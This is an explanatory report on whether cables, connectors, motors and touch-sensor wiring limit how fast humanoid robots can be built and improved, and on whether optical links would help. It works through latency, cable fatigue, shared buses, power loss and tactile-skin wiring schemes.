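# Do wiring and motors limit how fast robot bodies can multiply and improve, and would optical links help?

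## The parts of a robot body and three meanings of scaling

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a human, with a torso, two arms, usually two legs, and electric motors at or near the joints. Each independent direction in which a joint can move is one degree of freedom, and a humanoid may have thirty or more, according to *AI can’t outrun a humanoid’s hardware* (Friedrich, 2026). Each degree of freedom is driven by an actuator, which in most robots is a motor with its gears, bearings and housing. Sensors measure the robot's posture and surroundings, and computers control what it does next. The wires, connectors and circuits that carry power and data between these parts make up the interconnect. Most of the cables sit in a wiring harness, a bundle cut to length and fitted with connectors.

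Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Some forecasters expect the number to climb steeply once robots can build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, tentatively estimates that an early doubling would take about a year. Whether a robot's physical parts would slow that growth depends on how they work together, which is easiest to see in one small action.

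### How a hand closes on a cup

Friedrich's example is a robot that hands someone a cup of tea, which it must first grip. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a control system in which cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and position sensors throughout the body all feed one neural network. This network issues target positions for the joints 200 times a second. A second network turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. A third, slower network sits above these two and interprets the scene and the instruction. These figures come from the robot maker and cover only the steps up to the actuator commands.

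*AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what happens after the command. It describes a two-armed robot, built at the RAI Institute, that has a fixed base instead of legs. The robot's three-fingered hands are better suited to holding a baseball than a teacup, but the order of events is the same.

Soft pads on the palm and fingertips contain small barometers, 17 per hand, that detect contact as pressure. Each barometer is a taxel, a single touch-sensing point, like a pixel in an image. Together they locate a contact to about 3 mm and measure its force to about 0.1 newtons. A small computer in the back of the hand processes their readings, and only data passes at this stage.

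The main computer sends each motor drive a target position and speed, the torque (turning force, in newton-metres) that its model of the arm predicts the motion will need, and two gains, which determine how firmly the joint holds to its target. It sends these over EtherCAT, an industrial network that links the computer to the motor drives. Legged robots can use the same kind of network. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports one running at 1,000 to 4,000 exchanges a second on a 16 kg research robot.

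A motor drive is the circuit that feeds current to a motor, and it is where data and electrical power meet. Each drive computes:

torque = predicted torque + stiffness gain × (target position − measured position) + damping gain × (target speed − measured speed)

A finger that lags behind its target therefore gets more torque, in proportion to the lag. The drive divides the torque by the motor's torque constant, in newton-metres per ampere, to find the current it must send through the windings. A 48-volt supply outside the robot powers the whole machine and can deliver a peak of 300 amperes.

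Inside the motor, current produces torque on a fast-spinning rotor. Gears divide the rotor's speed by the gear reduction N, here 18.8, and multiply its torque by the same factor, before losses. This lets a small motor drive the finger with more strength, but it also multiplies the rotor's resistance to acceleration, measured at the finger, by N², here about 353. The multiplied resistance is called the reflected inertia.

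The parts after the gears transmit only force. The finger motors sit in the torso, and each pulls a cord 0.8 mm thick through a sheath 1.8 m long, the way a bicycle's brake lever pulls its cable. One cord bends both joints of a finger, so the shape of the cup determines how far each joint turns. When the finger touches the cup, the pressure under the pad rises and the sequence starts again.

The rates that Morgan and colleagues give translate into these times:

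| Step | What passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Touch sensors take a reading | Data | one every 5 ms |
| Main computer updates its commands | Data | one cycle every 1 ms |
| Message travels to the drives and back | Data | about 0.65 ms |
| Drive corrects position and speed | Data | every 0.25 ms |
| Drive corrects the motor current | Electrical power | every 0.06 ms |
| Motor, gears and cord close the finger | Force | about 80 ms |

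A full wait for a touch reading, a computer cycle and a round trip on the network take less than 7 ms in total, while closing the finger (the last row) takes 80 ms. Recognising the cup and deciding to grip it would add computation time. An instantaneous network would make this hand close less than 1% sooner.

Latency, the delay between an event and the robot's response, also matters because a joint that reacts late to its own errors overcorrects, and with enough delay it oscillates. A delay too short to noticeably affect the closing time can therefore still affect control. Morgan and colleagues credit the short delays of modern electronics with letting their lightly geared joints behave stiffly or softly on demand. When their robot tried to catch the fastest balls, however, the balls rebounded from the palm before the fingers could close. The team traced this to the limit on how much damping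 the control loop could apply while remaining stable.

AthenaZero sends force across the wrist by cord because its designers wanted a light arm, but the cords add friction, which limits the grip. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, lists six ways to transmit force to the fingers: small motors in the hand, rigid linkages, tendons pulled from the forearm, hybrids of these, hydraulics, and off-the-shelf servos at the joints. The choice determines what has to cross the wrist. The hand in *Aero Hand Open* (2026) carries its seven servos behind the palm and has only two outside connections, a 24-volt power input and a USB-C cable for data. A microcontroller on the hand controls the motors, which bend sixteen joints with about 12 newtons at each fingertip. The hand has no touch sensors, which helps keep the cabling simple. The hand in *A Tendon-Driven Five-Fingered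 Hand with Distributed Tactile Perception for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) has its actuators in the forearm, and its touch signals need a multi-channel acquisition unit that works in parallel with the motor commands.

### Size, number and quality

"Scaling" robot bodies can mean making them larger or smaller, making more of them, or making each generation better on whatever measures matter for the job, such as grip, speed, working life or price. Forecasts tend to combine these meanings. For example, Forethought describes factories that build "more and better" factories, and expects the machines to shrink as well, since smaller objects are faster to build.

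A part can limit one kind of scaling without limiting the others. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared the world's output of each component with the amount in a humanoid. The world makes 30 million tons of wiring a year, easily enough for a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in robot production. It makes too few precision gears for such an increase. Current output of the scarcest types would supply roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no one else bought any.

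Wiring can still constrain an individual robot. The cables and sheaths that cross AthenaZero's joints push back when they bend, and the team had to guard against those forces distorting its model of the arm. This difficulty does not depend on how many robots are built, and a larger copper supply would not remove it.

A design choice can also improve a robot on one measure and make it worse on another. AthenaZero uses low gear ratios to reduce reflected inertia. In a pendulum test, its wrist yielded to a knock as if it weighed 0.83 kg, compared with 3.3 kg for the Franka Research 3, a widely used commercial arm. But the low gear ratios also mean that it overheats if it holds more than 2 kg at full stretch for long, so it is better suited to catching than to carrying.

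Some limits do fall into more than one category. Pei argues that durability under realistic loads has replaced the number of degrees of freedom as the binding constraint on robot hands. Companies that install the hands report that some popular models fail after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object. Makers rate the leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles, which is one to two months of work for a warehouse robot making 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. Pei warns against treating that as a replacement interval, because the ratings and the warehouse work may not involve the same loads or the same definition of failure. If hands do last about that long, a growing robot population would need a steady supply of spares, and poor durability would also hold down the number of working robots.

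### What counts as a bottleneck

A robot's bottleneck is the part that, if improved by a given factor, would most improve the whole robot. Which part that is depends on the goal. One part limits how quickly a hand closes, another limits how cheap the robot can be, and perhaps a third limits how many robots can be built.

For quantities that add up across the parts, such as time, mass or cost, a short calculation gives the most that any one part can contribute. Let the whole be 1 and let the part account for a share p of it. Improve the part by a factor s, so that it takes, weighs or costs s times less, and leave everything else as it was. The whole falls from 1 to (1 − p) + p/s. It has therefore improved by a factor of

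1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If p = 0.1 and s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the factor approaches 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Even if a component that makes up a tenth of a robot's cost became free, the same money would buy only about 11% more robots. Computer engineers know this result as Amdahl's law.

By this formula, a modest price cut for a component that makes up much of the robot's cost can save more than a large cut for a minor component. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* identifies actuators as by far the largest cost driver in a humanoid. If they made up half the cost, to take an illustrative figure, a 20% cut in their price would save as much as eliminating a component that made up 10%.

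The calculation assumes that changing one part leaves everything else the same, which is often untrue in robots. If a lighter hand allows a smaller motor at the shoulder, the total saving in mass exceeds the hand's own share. The effects of delay inside a feedback loop do not simply add up either, as the missed catches showed.

Production is the clearest exception. Supplies of different parts do not add together, because a robot missing even one gearbox cannot be finished, so the scarcest part limits output. In Denain and Rivière's figures, the reference humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes and four cycloidal ones, which suit different joints. The world's output of each type is enough for about 500,000 robots, so doubling the supply of only one type would not allow any more humanoids of that design to be built.

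### The case that bodies will fall behind

The argument under examination is that robot bodies improve more slowly than AI, which improves at the speed of software, and that the gap will widen unless light replaces electrical signalling or self-improving software learns to redesign the body. It combines claims from robotics, photonics and forecasting, and none of the writers named here defends all of it.

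Software copies almost instantly, as Denain and Rivière point out, whereas a factory has to assemble each robot from physical components. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. Within robotics, Morgan and colleagues write that learning and perception for manipulation have surged while hardware has lagged, so most researchers still depend on a few commercial platforms designed decades ago. Friedrich makes the same complaint about components, writing that AI can choose to pick up the cup, but each joint still has to measure its position, current and torque and continuously correct its motion. As a managing director at the chip maker Allegro MicroSystems, he has a commercial reason to stress the joint, but his description of it matches AthenaZero's.

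Selvaraj and Kuosmanen (2026) make a deeper version of the argument in *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*. They borrow the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea that a field moves fast through feedback, when its products help make their successors. Better chips run better chip-design software, and AI models now write much of the code that their developers use to train the next models. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen argue that a better robot contributes nothing comparable, just as an Airbus jet doesn't design the next Airbus. The one exception they allow is the data that a fleet of robots collects, but robots collect it in real time. The two founded a company that rents out robots for testing, so they have a commercial interest in the claim that the hardware cycle is slow.

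Forethought's forecast requires the opposite, since it involves factories full of robots making robots. Much of this disagreement arises because scaling can mean making more robots or making better ones. A robot that tightens screws on an assembly line helps increase the number of robots but doesn't improve the design of the next model. Denain and Rivière note that robotic arms already do this kind of work. The feedback loop for quantity therefore exists today in a weak form, while the loop for quality still depends mostly on human engineers and their test benches.

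Self-improving software might close that second loop by designing better parts, controllers and factories. Selvaraj and Kuosmanen see early signs of this in coding agents that write mechanical parts as programs, though they expect maintaining physical robots to stay slow. How much such software would achieve depends partly on whether hardware or software is the tighter limit now. People still dispute this, as in the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*

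The other proposed solution is optical links, which carry data as light through a fibre or open space. IEEE's *Optical interconnections* explains that a component at the sending end turns an electrical signal into light and one at the receiving end turns it back. A device that does both is called a transceiver. NTT (2025), a telecommunications company with an interest in the technology, claims that photonic networks can drastically reduce latency and calls latency one of the most critical factors in robotics. Its claim is about networks and computing in general, so it provides little evidence about the half-metre of cable between a robot's elbow and fingertip.

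*Rethinking how robots move* (Clark, 2025) describes a soft arm from a Rice University laboratory that has no onboard electronics or wiring. The arm is made of a light-responsive polymer, and laser beams power and steer it from a distance. It can bend around an obstacle and hit a ball. Light replaces both the wires and the motor in this arm, whereas an optical data link only carries data. A fibre that brought commands to AthenaZero's finger would leave the motor and gears in place and would not shorten the 80 milliseconds.

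## Carrying power and data through moving joints

A robot's cables cross joints that bend and twist all day, while the cables in a desktop computer hardly move once installed. The robot's cables also often pass through openings barely wider than the cables themselves, beside motor drives that give off electrical noise.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* provides data for roughly estimating how often walking bends a cable in a robot's knee. The company estimates that Figure 02, its second humanoid model, took 1.2 million steps in about 1,250 hours at a car plant, where it loaded sheet metal in ten-hour weekday shifts. Each leg took about 480 steps an hour. On that schedule, a cable across the knee would bend about 1.25 million times a year.

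### How moving cables fail

When a wire bends, the metal on the outside of the curve stretches and the metal on the inside shortens. Enough repetitions crack the copper, even if no single bend comes close to breaking it. McCorquodale (2014), in *Development of a Fatigue Analysis Tool to Predict Cable Flex Life*, a thesis written in partnership with the manufacturer Axon' Cable, calculates the strain (the fraction by which the metal stretches) like this:

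strain = strand radius / bend radius

Flexible cables divide their copper into many fine strands because thinner strands stretch less when bent. A copper strand 0.127 mm thick, bent around a radius of 24 mm, stretches by about 0.26% (half its thickness divided by the radius). A solid wire containing 1 mm² of copper is 1.13 mm thick and would stretch by about 2.4% around the same curve. McCorquodale found that the life of a stranded conductor depends mainly on the thickness of each strand, and much less on the thickness of the whole conductor.

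To test this, McCorquodale ran three cables back and forth through an S-shaped bend between two pulleys, with an inner bend radius of 20 mm. A conductor counted as failed once its resistance rose by 5% or its readings became intermittent. In one cable, the conductors with 0.16 mm strands failed after about 20,000 cycles and those with 0.127 mm strands after about 45,000. Across all three cables, the conductors that failed lasted between 20,000 and 60,000 cycles, and some survived the whole test. The conductor insulation also survived, but dissection revealed cracks in an inner jacket of one cable.

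The weakest part was the screen, a braid of fine wires that surrounds the cable and keeps out electrical interference. Strain concentrates where the wires cross. One outer braid failed after only 6,000 cycles. A cable can therefore lose much of its protection against interference while its conductors still work.

If the knee cable of a robot like Figure 02 bent as sharply as these test cables, it would reach 20,000 to 60,000 bends in about 40 to 125 hours of work. Few buyers would accept that, so designers need gentler bends or tougher cables. Passing a standard test doesn't show that a cable is tough enough. According to Machine Design's *When Flexible Cable Doesn't Flex for Long*, the flexing test in the UL 1582 standard stops after 15,000 cycles, which the knee would reach in about three shifts. Makers of cables for moving machinery often run similar tests for millions of cycles. The cable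 maker igus reports that one of its Ethernet cables for industrial robots survived 22 million twists of 180 degrees in each direction per metre of cable. At the knee's rate of 480 cycles an hour, that many cycles would take nearly 18 years of ten-hour weekday shifts.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the cables differ and igus tested twisting instead of bending. The igus figure is per metre, so the length of cable free to twist also matters a great deal in a robot. If a joint turns 90 degrees each way and leaves only 10 cm of cable free, the cable twists 900 degrees per metre, five times as much as in the igus test. A large factory arm has room for a long, loose loop of cable, but a humanoid's wrist doesn't.

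One common remedy is to run the cable through the middle of the joint. *Berkeley Humanoid* calls cable endurance a key factor in the robot's reliability, because friction and vibration tear cables. Most of the robot's actuators have hollow shafts, so the cables pass along the axis of rotation, where the joint's movement pulls on them least. But according to Menlo's *Electronics and Wiring*, the manual for a humanoid called Asimov 1, some connectors may not fit through the hollow joints, so the assembler must thread the wire before attaching the connector.

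Connectors fail in other ways. Gore, another cable maker, warns that bending and vibration break crimped and soldered joints, and that unsupported cables fail where they meet the connector. Gore sells a remedy, but research robots have the same problem. *A Chain-Driven, Sandwich-Legged Quadruped Robot* (2025) notes that erratic movement on rough ground can disconnect the actuator wires, so the robot's designers clamped them with strain reliefs. *StaccaToe* (2024), which describes a single robot leg, explains that a loose connection can add noise to a signal or interrupt communication, and that a control loop acting on bad readings can wreck the hardware.

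Even an intact cable picks up interference. A motor drive controls current by switching its supply voltage on and off thousands of times a second, and each switch can induce a small pulse in nearby wires. The pulse does little harm to a digital message, which the receiver can check for errors, but it directly alters an analogue sensor voltage. The humanoid in *PANDORA* (2024) needs hardware filters to remove motor noise and mains hum from its force and current readings.

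There is much less data from working robots than from test benches. Figure names the forearm as the top hardware failure point at BMW and blames its tight packaging, three degrees of freedom and heat. For the next model, the company removed the forearm's communications board and the associated moving cables. But Figure gives no count of failures and doesn't separate broken cables from failed electronics or overheated parts. SlashGear's *Boston Dynamics' Atlas Robot Just Got A Major Upgrade* reports that the latest Atlas humanoid has no wires across its rotating parts, because breaking wires had been one of the biggest reliability problems in humanoids. Both manufacturers thus considered moving cables enough of a problem to remove them, but neither account shows how often the cables broke.

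### Replacing a hundred wires with sixteen

The simplest way to wire a robot is to run a separate cable from the central computer to every device. NASA's first Robonaut, a humanoid torso meant to help astronauts, worked this way. Diftler, Radford and colleagues report in *Robonaut 2* that each main arm cable needed more than 100 conductors, which made it too thick to fit inside the arm. Technicians often damaged the cable while servicing something else, and the wires were often the reason for repairs. From experience with this and other robots, the team concluded that reliability falls as the number of wires rises, though they give no failure rates.

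Robonaut 2 needed only 16 conductors in each main arm cable because it used a shared bus, a set of wires that many devices use in turn. Each message carries an address, so a controller can pick out the commands meant for it. Only six wires enter the forearm, which contains 18 motors for the fingers and wrist.

Asimov 1 uses the same idea with even fewer wires. Menlo connects the six actuators of each leg in a chain from hip to ankle. Four conductors run from one actuator to the next, two for battery power and two for CAN, a data bus first developed for cars. If each actuator had its own four-wire cable from the torso, 24 conductors would enter the leg. In general, n devices with k wires each need n × k wires through the first joint if cabled separately, but only k if they share a bus.

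The bus works well only if each actuator, or small group of actuators, has its own controller. In the first Robonaut, the central processor ran the joints' control loops, which limited their speed. Robonaut 2 moved the loops into the arm, where they run 10,000 times a second. *Design, analysis and control of the series-parallel hybrid RH5 humanoid robot* (2021) describes a similar arrangement. Electronics beside each actuator correct motor current 32,000 times a second, speed 4,000 times and position 1,000 times, so the fastest corrections never have to cross a joint. The central computer exchanges messages with these electronics 1,000 times a second.

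CAN and EtherCAT are common choices for the bus. In CAN, devices take turns sending short messages over one pair of wires. The two wires carry opposite signals and the receiver measures the difference between them, so noise that affects both equally cancels out. EtherCAT sends a longer message past every device in order, and each device reads its commands and inserts its replies as the message passes. The six-legged robot in *Bruce* (2020) uses EtherCAT to connect 18 actuator boards and updates them 800 times a second.

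Sharing a cable makes a break more damaging. If the cable breaks at the top of Asimov 1's leg, all six actuators lose both power and commands, whereas a break in one of six separate cables would disable only one actuator. The patent *Systems and methods for redundant network communication in a robot* proposes a backup so that a single fault doesn't take down the whole network. A second path usually needs more cable, which adds back some of the wiring that the bus removed.

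Radio could in principle replace the data wires, though the motors would still need power cables. *Silicone Ethernet (SEth)* (2026) explains that ordinary wireless links are a poor fit for control because Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices compete for the channel and try again after a collision. Messages that usually arrive quickly therefore sometimes arrive late, and a control loop needs every message on time.

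### Cameras need far more data than joints

Suppose that a humanoid has 40 joints and that each exchanges 64 bytes with the central computer 1,000 times a second, counting commands, measurements and addresses. A byte is 8 bits, so the total is:

40 × 1,000 × 64 × 8 = 20.5 million bits per second

That is about 20 Mbit/s. Robonaut 2's bus runs at 50 Mbit/s and standard EtherCAT at 100 Mbit/s, so either has enough raw capacity for every joint in the robot.

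The older form of CAN could be too slow for a leg with six actuators. It runs at no more than 1 Mbit/s and carries at most 8 bytes of data per message. With addressing and error checks, each full message takes at least 0.11 ms to send. Each update needs a command and a reply for every actuator, and these twelve messages take at least 1.3 ms, which limits the leg to about 750 updates a second. Designers can use a newer, faster version of CAN or split the robot into separate branches. Menlo uses six branches, so the legs, arms, waist and neck don't share the same wires.

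A camera is in another class. An uncompressed colour image of 1920 × 1080 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, sent 60 times a second, requires:

1,920 × 1,080 × 24 × 60 = 2.99 billion bits per second

One such camera produces about 3 Gbit/s, nearly 150 times as much data as all 40 joints together. Molex (2026) announced a connector for humanoid joints that carries 1 Gbit/s along with power, so the camera would need three of these links. The announcement shows only that such a product exists.

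A designer can compress the video, which adds some delay and loses some detail, or use a smaller image. A 640 × 480 camera at 30 frames a second needs about 220 Mbit/s uncompressed and would fit through one such connector. A head camera's cable may only have to cross the neck, whereas a camera in the palm sends its data through the wrist, elbow and shoulder. Cameras therefore determine how much data the interconnect must carry, and joint control adds very little. Dense touch sensing also adds data, but the number of connections it needs is the harder problem.

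### Where the milliseconds go

Electrical signals travel through cable at roughly two-thirds the speed of light, or 200 million metres per second, so 2 m of cable delays a signal by 10 nanoseconds. Light in a glass fibre travels at about the same speed.

The table below follows one correction to a robot's leg, from a new reading to a small visible movement. The network figures come from AthenaZero, the two-armed robot described earlier, and the rest are illustrative. The last step assumes a leg with an inertia of 1 kg·m² and a hip motor that delivers 50 N·m. A leg starting from rest takes √(2 × θ × inertia / torque) to turn through an angle θ. Turning 0.1 radian, about 6 degrees, therefore takes √(2 × 0.1 × 1 / 50) seconds, or 63 ms.

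| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Signal travels along 2 m of cable | 0.00001 ms | Speed of signals in cable |
| Message makes a round trip on the network | 0.65 ms | Morgan and colleagues |
| Reading waits for the next computer cycle | Up to 1 ms | 1,000 cycles a second |
| Computer works out a response | 2 ms | Assumption |
| Current builds up in the motor | 1 ms | Assumption |
| Leg turns 6 degrees | 63 ms | Calculated from assumed torque and inertia |

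The total is about 68 ms, and the leg's own inertia accounts for over 90% of it. As with AthenaZero's hand, a faster network would barely help, but either halving the leg's inertia or doubling the torque would save about 18 ms.

Small delays still count inside a feedback loop, as AthenaZero's missed catches showed. How far a correction lags behind the error depends on how quickly the error changes:

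lag in degrees = 360 × frequency × delay

The network round trip and the wait for the computer add up to 1.65 ms. For an error that oscillates 20 times a second, this delay is a lag of 12 degrees, which most controllers tolerate easily. At 100 oscillations a second, the lag is 59 degrees, enough to use up the safety margin of a typical loop and start the joint oscillating. The cable's 10-nanosecond delay adds less than a thousandth of a degree. The loop is therefore limited by the network's and computer's schedules, and designers usually address this by handling the fast corrections beside the motor, as in RH5 and Robonaut 2.

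Animals manage with far slower wiring. In *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, More and Donelan (2018) combined experiments with published measurements to estimate the delay in the stretch reflex, the fastest response of a mammal's nervous system to a disturbance of its limbs. They measured from when the muscle is stretched to when it reaches peak force. The delay is about 31 × M^0.21 milliseconds for an animal of M kilograms, or 10 ms for a shrew and 180 ms for an elephant.

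For a 70 kg mammal, their formulas give a delay of about 75 ms. Nerve fibres account for about 19 ms of this, and sensing and the two junctions between cells for about 2 ms. Most of the rest is muscle, which makes up about 70% of the delay at every size. The comparable rows of the table, those before the robot's leg moves, add up to less than 5 ms. On those assumptions, a robot could start pushing back in about a fifteenth of the time a mammal of its size would take.

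More and Donelan also compared the reflex delay with the time a foot spends on the ground. At a full sprint, the delay takes up most of that time, so the animal can barely correct a step before it ends. Mammals compensate partly by predicting what will happen and partly through limbs that steady themselves mechanically. A robot with stiff joints gets less mechanical help and so needs a faster control loop, but the animals show that slow signalling doesn't rule out agile movement.

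Moving the limb takes time as well. *Scaling of inertial delays in terrestrial mammals* finds that the time needed to overcome inertia grows faster with body mass (M) than reflex delay does, as M^0.28 for swinging a limb and M^0.35 for recovering posture. *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits* (Mohamed Thangal, More and colleagues, 2026) treats delay and muscle force as separate limits on how quickly an animal can recover from a disturbance. Electronics greatly relax the delay limit but not the force limit, which in a robot depends on its motors.

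### What it takes to power a knee

*Mechanical control* explains that packing more fibres into a nerve requires thinner fibres, which conduct more slowly. A thinner copper wire carries a signal about as fast as a thick one over these distances, but its higher resistance wastes more power.

Take a knee that draws 480 watts while the robot climbs a stair. From a 48-volt supply, it needs 480/48 = 10 amperes. Suppose that the cable from the torso is 1 m long and that each conductor contains 1 mm² of copper. The current travels out and back, so it passes through 2 m of wire with a total resistance of about 0.035 ohms. The power lost as heat is the current squared times the resistance:

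I²R = 10² × 0.035 = 3.5 watts

The cable loses less than 1% of the power supplied. If the motor and gears are 80% efficient, they lose 96 watts, 27 times as much.

Doubling the supply voltage halves the current and cuts the loss in the cable to a quarter. Alternatively, the designer can keep the same loss and use a quarter of the copper:

| Supply voltage | Current for 480 W | Loss in the 1 mm² cable | Copper per conductor for a 3.5 W loss |
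|---|---|---|---|
| 24 V | 20 A | 14 W | 4 mm² |
| 48 V | 10 A | 3.5 W | 1 mm² |
| 96 V | 5 A | 0.9 W | 0.25 mm² |

Using less copper is usually more valuable, because a thinner cable weighs less and fits more easily through a hollow joint. But a higher voltage does little to reduce heat in the motor. A motor wound for twice the voltage has twice as many turns of wire with half the cross-sectional area. It needs half the current for the same torque, but its winding resistance is four times as high, so it loses the same amount of power as heat. Above about 60 volts, a robot also generally needs stronger protection against electric shock.

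The position of the motor drive can matter more than the voltage. A robot holding a deep squat produces torque at the knee without moving it. Suppose this takes 30 amperes through windings with a resistance of 0.1 ohms, producing 90 watts of heat. A drive beside the motor converts a small current at 48 volts into a large current at low voltage. It draws only about 1.9 amperes through the cable, which loses about 0.1 watts. If the drive were in the torso, the full 30 amperes would travel down the leg. A cable with the same resistance as the first would lose 31.5 watts and carry the drive's electrical noise past every sensor on the way.

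A drive in the leg still has to get rid of its own heat. In *A Chain-Driven, Sandwich-Legged Quadruped Robot*, the knee drives overheated and reduced the robot's running time until the designers added custom heat sinks.

Chained wiring concentrates current near the body. If three joints in one leg each draw 10 amperes at once, the first stretch of cable carries 30 amperes and produces nine times as much heat per metre as it would for one joint. The contacts in Molex's joint connector carry up to 15 amperes, which is 720 watts at 48 volts, enough for the knee alone but only half of what the three joints draw. At 96 volts, the same current would deliver 1,440 watts, exactly enough for all three. On these figures, a higher voltage saves little energy but eases the tightest limit in the wiring, which is at the hip connector. The largest loss is still heat in the motor and gears.

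## Getting touch signals out of a robot's skin and hands

A camera can send millions of pixels down one cable because they all sit on one chip. Touch sensors have to be wherever contact happens, so they spread across fingers, palms and arms, and each one needs its own path to a computer. Suppose a robot has 10,000 taxels and reads each one 100 times a second, with 12 bits per reading:

10,000 × 100 × 12 = 12 million bits per second

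That is 12 Mbit/s, less than the robot's 40 joints exchange and less than 1% of the output of one high-definition camera. This much data is easy to carry but hard to collect from 10,000 places.

Human skin has many more sensing points than that. *Single-Pixel Tactile Skin via Compressive Sampling* (Slepyan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 230,000 mechanoreceptors, the nerve endings that respond to pressure, stretch and vibration, spread over roughly 2 m².

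### Four ways to wire 10,000 taxels

If every taxel has its own wire, 10,000 wires leave the skin, plus a shared return. Even with insulated wires only 0.2 mm thick, the bundle would be about 22 mm across, and much of it would have to pass through the wrists and elbows.

A grid needs far fewer wires. The taxels sit where 100 row wires cross 100 column wires, and each is a patch of material whose electrical resistance falls under pressure. To read one taxel, the controller selects its row and column and measures the current between them. The 200 wires would make a bundle about 3 mm thick. A square grid of n taxels needs 2√n wires, so four times as many taxels need only twice as many wires. *Non-Imaging Optical Tactile Sensors for Robotics*, a 2026 review by Wu, Feng and colleagues, describes a skin that fits this formula, with 144 elements on 24 signal wires and a ground wire.

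One drawback of the grid is crosstalk. If an object presses three corners of a rectangle in the grid, current can flow through those three taxels and make the fourth corner also look pressed. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *An Event-Driven E-Skin System with Dynamic Binary Scanning*, avoid this by holding the unselected rows at the same voltage as the columns, so that no current flows between them. This requires switches and amplifiers at the edge of the grid.

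The other price is delay, because the controller reads the taxels in turn:

time for a full reading = number of taxels × time per taxel + fixed overhead

Wu and colleagues cite tests in which going from 100 sensing points to 1,000 cut the rate from 380 full readings a second to 38. Each point took about 0.026 ms, so 10,000 points would take 0.26 seconds, long enough for a dropped cup to fall about a third of a metre. Reading all 100 columns of a 10,000-point grid at once would cut the delay to about 2.6 ms, but would need 100 converters to turn the currents into numbers.

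A shared bus reduces the wiring to a few conductors, but each taxel then needs a chip to measure the pressure and label the message. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Design of scalable orthogonal digital encoding architecture for large-area flexible tactile sensing*, used only one data wire for 16 taxels. Each taxel's microcontroller has its own sequence of high and low voltages, which it sends unchanged for a 1 and inverted for a 0. All the signals travel at once, and the receiver can separate them because the sequences are orthogonal, which means that multiplying any two step by step and adding up the results gives zero.

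A 10-bit reading from 16 taxels takes 10 × 16 pulses of 0.05 ms, or 8 ms, and the team allowed 12.8 ms to keep successive readings apart. They calculate that shorter pulses would keep the delay below 20 ms even with thousands of taxels. But to stay below 20 ms with 10,000 taxels, each sequence would need 16,384 steps and each pulse could last only about 0.12 microseconds. The prototype's circuits take 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds to switch. The pressure-sensitive rubber had a response time of 740 ms, so faster wiring alone would not have made the skin respond quickly.

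Slepyan and colleagues also use one output wire, but they need fewer measurements than there are taxels. A microcontroller in each of the 100 taxels applies a pseudo-random voltage, and the wire carries the sum of the resulting currents. Each new set of voltages produces another sum. Because most contacts form simple patches, software can reconstruct the pressure pattern from a few sums and a library of earlier touches. Twenty sums, taken at an effective 3,500 frames a second, were enough to identify with at least 98% accuracy which of 17 objects was pressing on the skin. Larger objects needed more sums for an accurate outline.

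Scaling this design to 10,000 taxels would take 10,000 microcontrollers. Each has eight pins, so the skin would contain 80,000 soldered contacts that would all have to survive bending.

A compromise is to divide the skin into panels. Forty panels of 16 × 16 taxels give 10,240 points. Each panel's 32 row and column wires end at its edge, where one chip reads them and connects to the bus. The panels work in parallel, so at 0.026 ms per taxel, the whole skin could be read in about 7 ms.

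| Wiring for about 10,000 taxels | Wires leaving the skin | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| One wire per taxel | 10,000 | A bundle about 22 mm thick |
| One 100 × 100 grid | 200 | Crosstalk, and 260 ms per reading with one converter |
| A chip at every taxel, on a bus | About 4 | 10,000 chips in a flexible skin |
| 40 gridded panels, on a bus | About 4 | 40 chips, and many short wires inside each panel |

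AthenaZero's hand uses the panel design on a smaller scale, with a computer in the back of the hand that collects the touch readings before they leave it. With enough local electronics, a robot can avoid running too many touch wires through its joints. But the skin still contains wires and contacts that bend and rub with every grasp.

### Sending only the changes

Most of a robot's skin touches nothing most of the time, so reading every taxel repeatedly produces mostly unchanged values. In event-based signalling, a taxel sends a message only when its reading changes.

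Lee, Tan and colleagues (2019) describe an influential early design, the Asynchronously Coded Electronic Skin (ACES), in *A neuro-inspired artificial peripheral nervous system for scalable electronic skins*. They built it with up to 240 sensors. Each sensor sends its own pattern of pulses down one shared conductor, and a decoder recognises the patterns even when they overlap. The delay stayed at 1 ms regardless of the number of sensors. The team expected the method to work beyond 10,000 sensors, though eeNews Europe's *e skin outperforms human sensory nervous system* calls that capacity theoretical and notes that every sensor contains a microcontroller.

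*Event-Driven Visual-Tactile Sensing and Learning for Robots* (2020) describes a robot fingertip with 39 taxels that uses ACES. *ST-MNIST* (2020) used ACES to record people writing digits on a touch sensor whose taxels responded to changing pressure but not to steady force. A robot with such a skin would get a burst of signals if a cup slipped but none while it held the cup still, so it would have to remember the last grip force or measure it some other way.

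Li and colleagues get a similar saving from a plain 16 × 16 grid with no chips in the skin. Their controller first connects all the rows together. If the combined resistance of a column has dropped, something is touching that column, and the controller finds the position by testing half of the remaining rows at a time. The team's formula for the average number of scans is ½(√n + log₂n) for n taxels. That is 12 scans for this grid, compared with an average of 128 when checking the taxels one by one. For 10,000 taxels, it is about 57 instead of 5,000.

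The controller then reads a 3 × 3 patch around the strongest contact. This suited the test, in which people wrote digits on a flat pad and the system recognised 92% of them. A hand holding a cup touches it in several places, so a controller that follows only the strongest contact could miss a slip under another finger.

### How much touch does skilled work need?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that today's humanoids will not become dexterous without a rich sense of touch, and that training them on videos of human hands leaves out the information they need.

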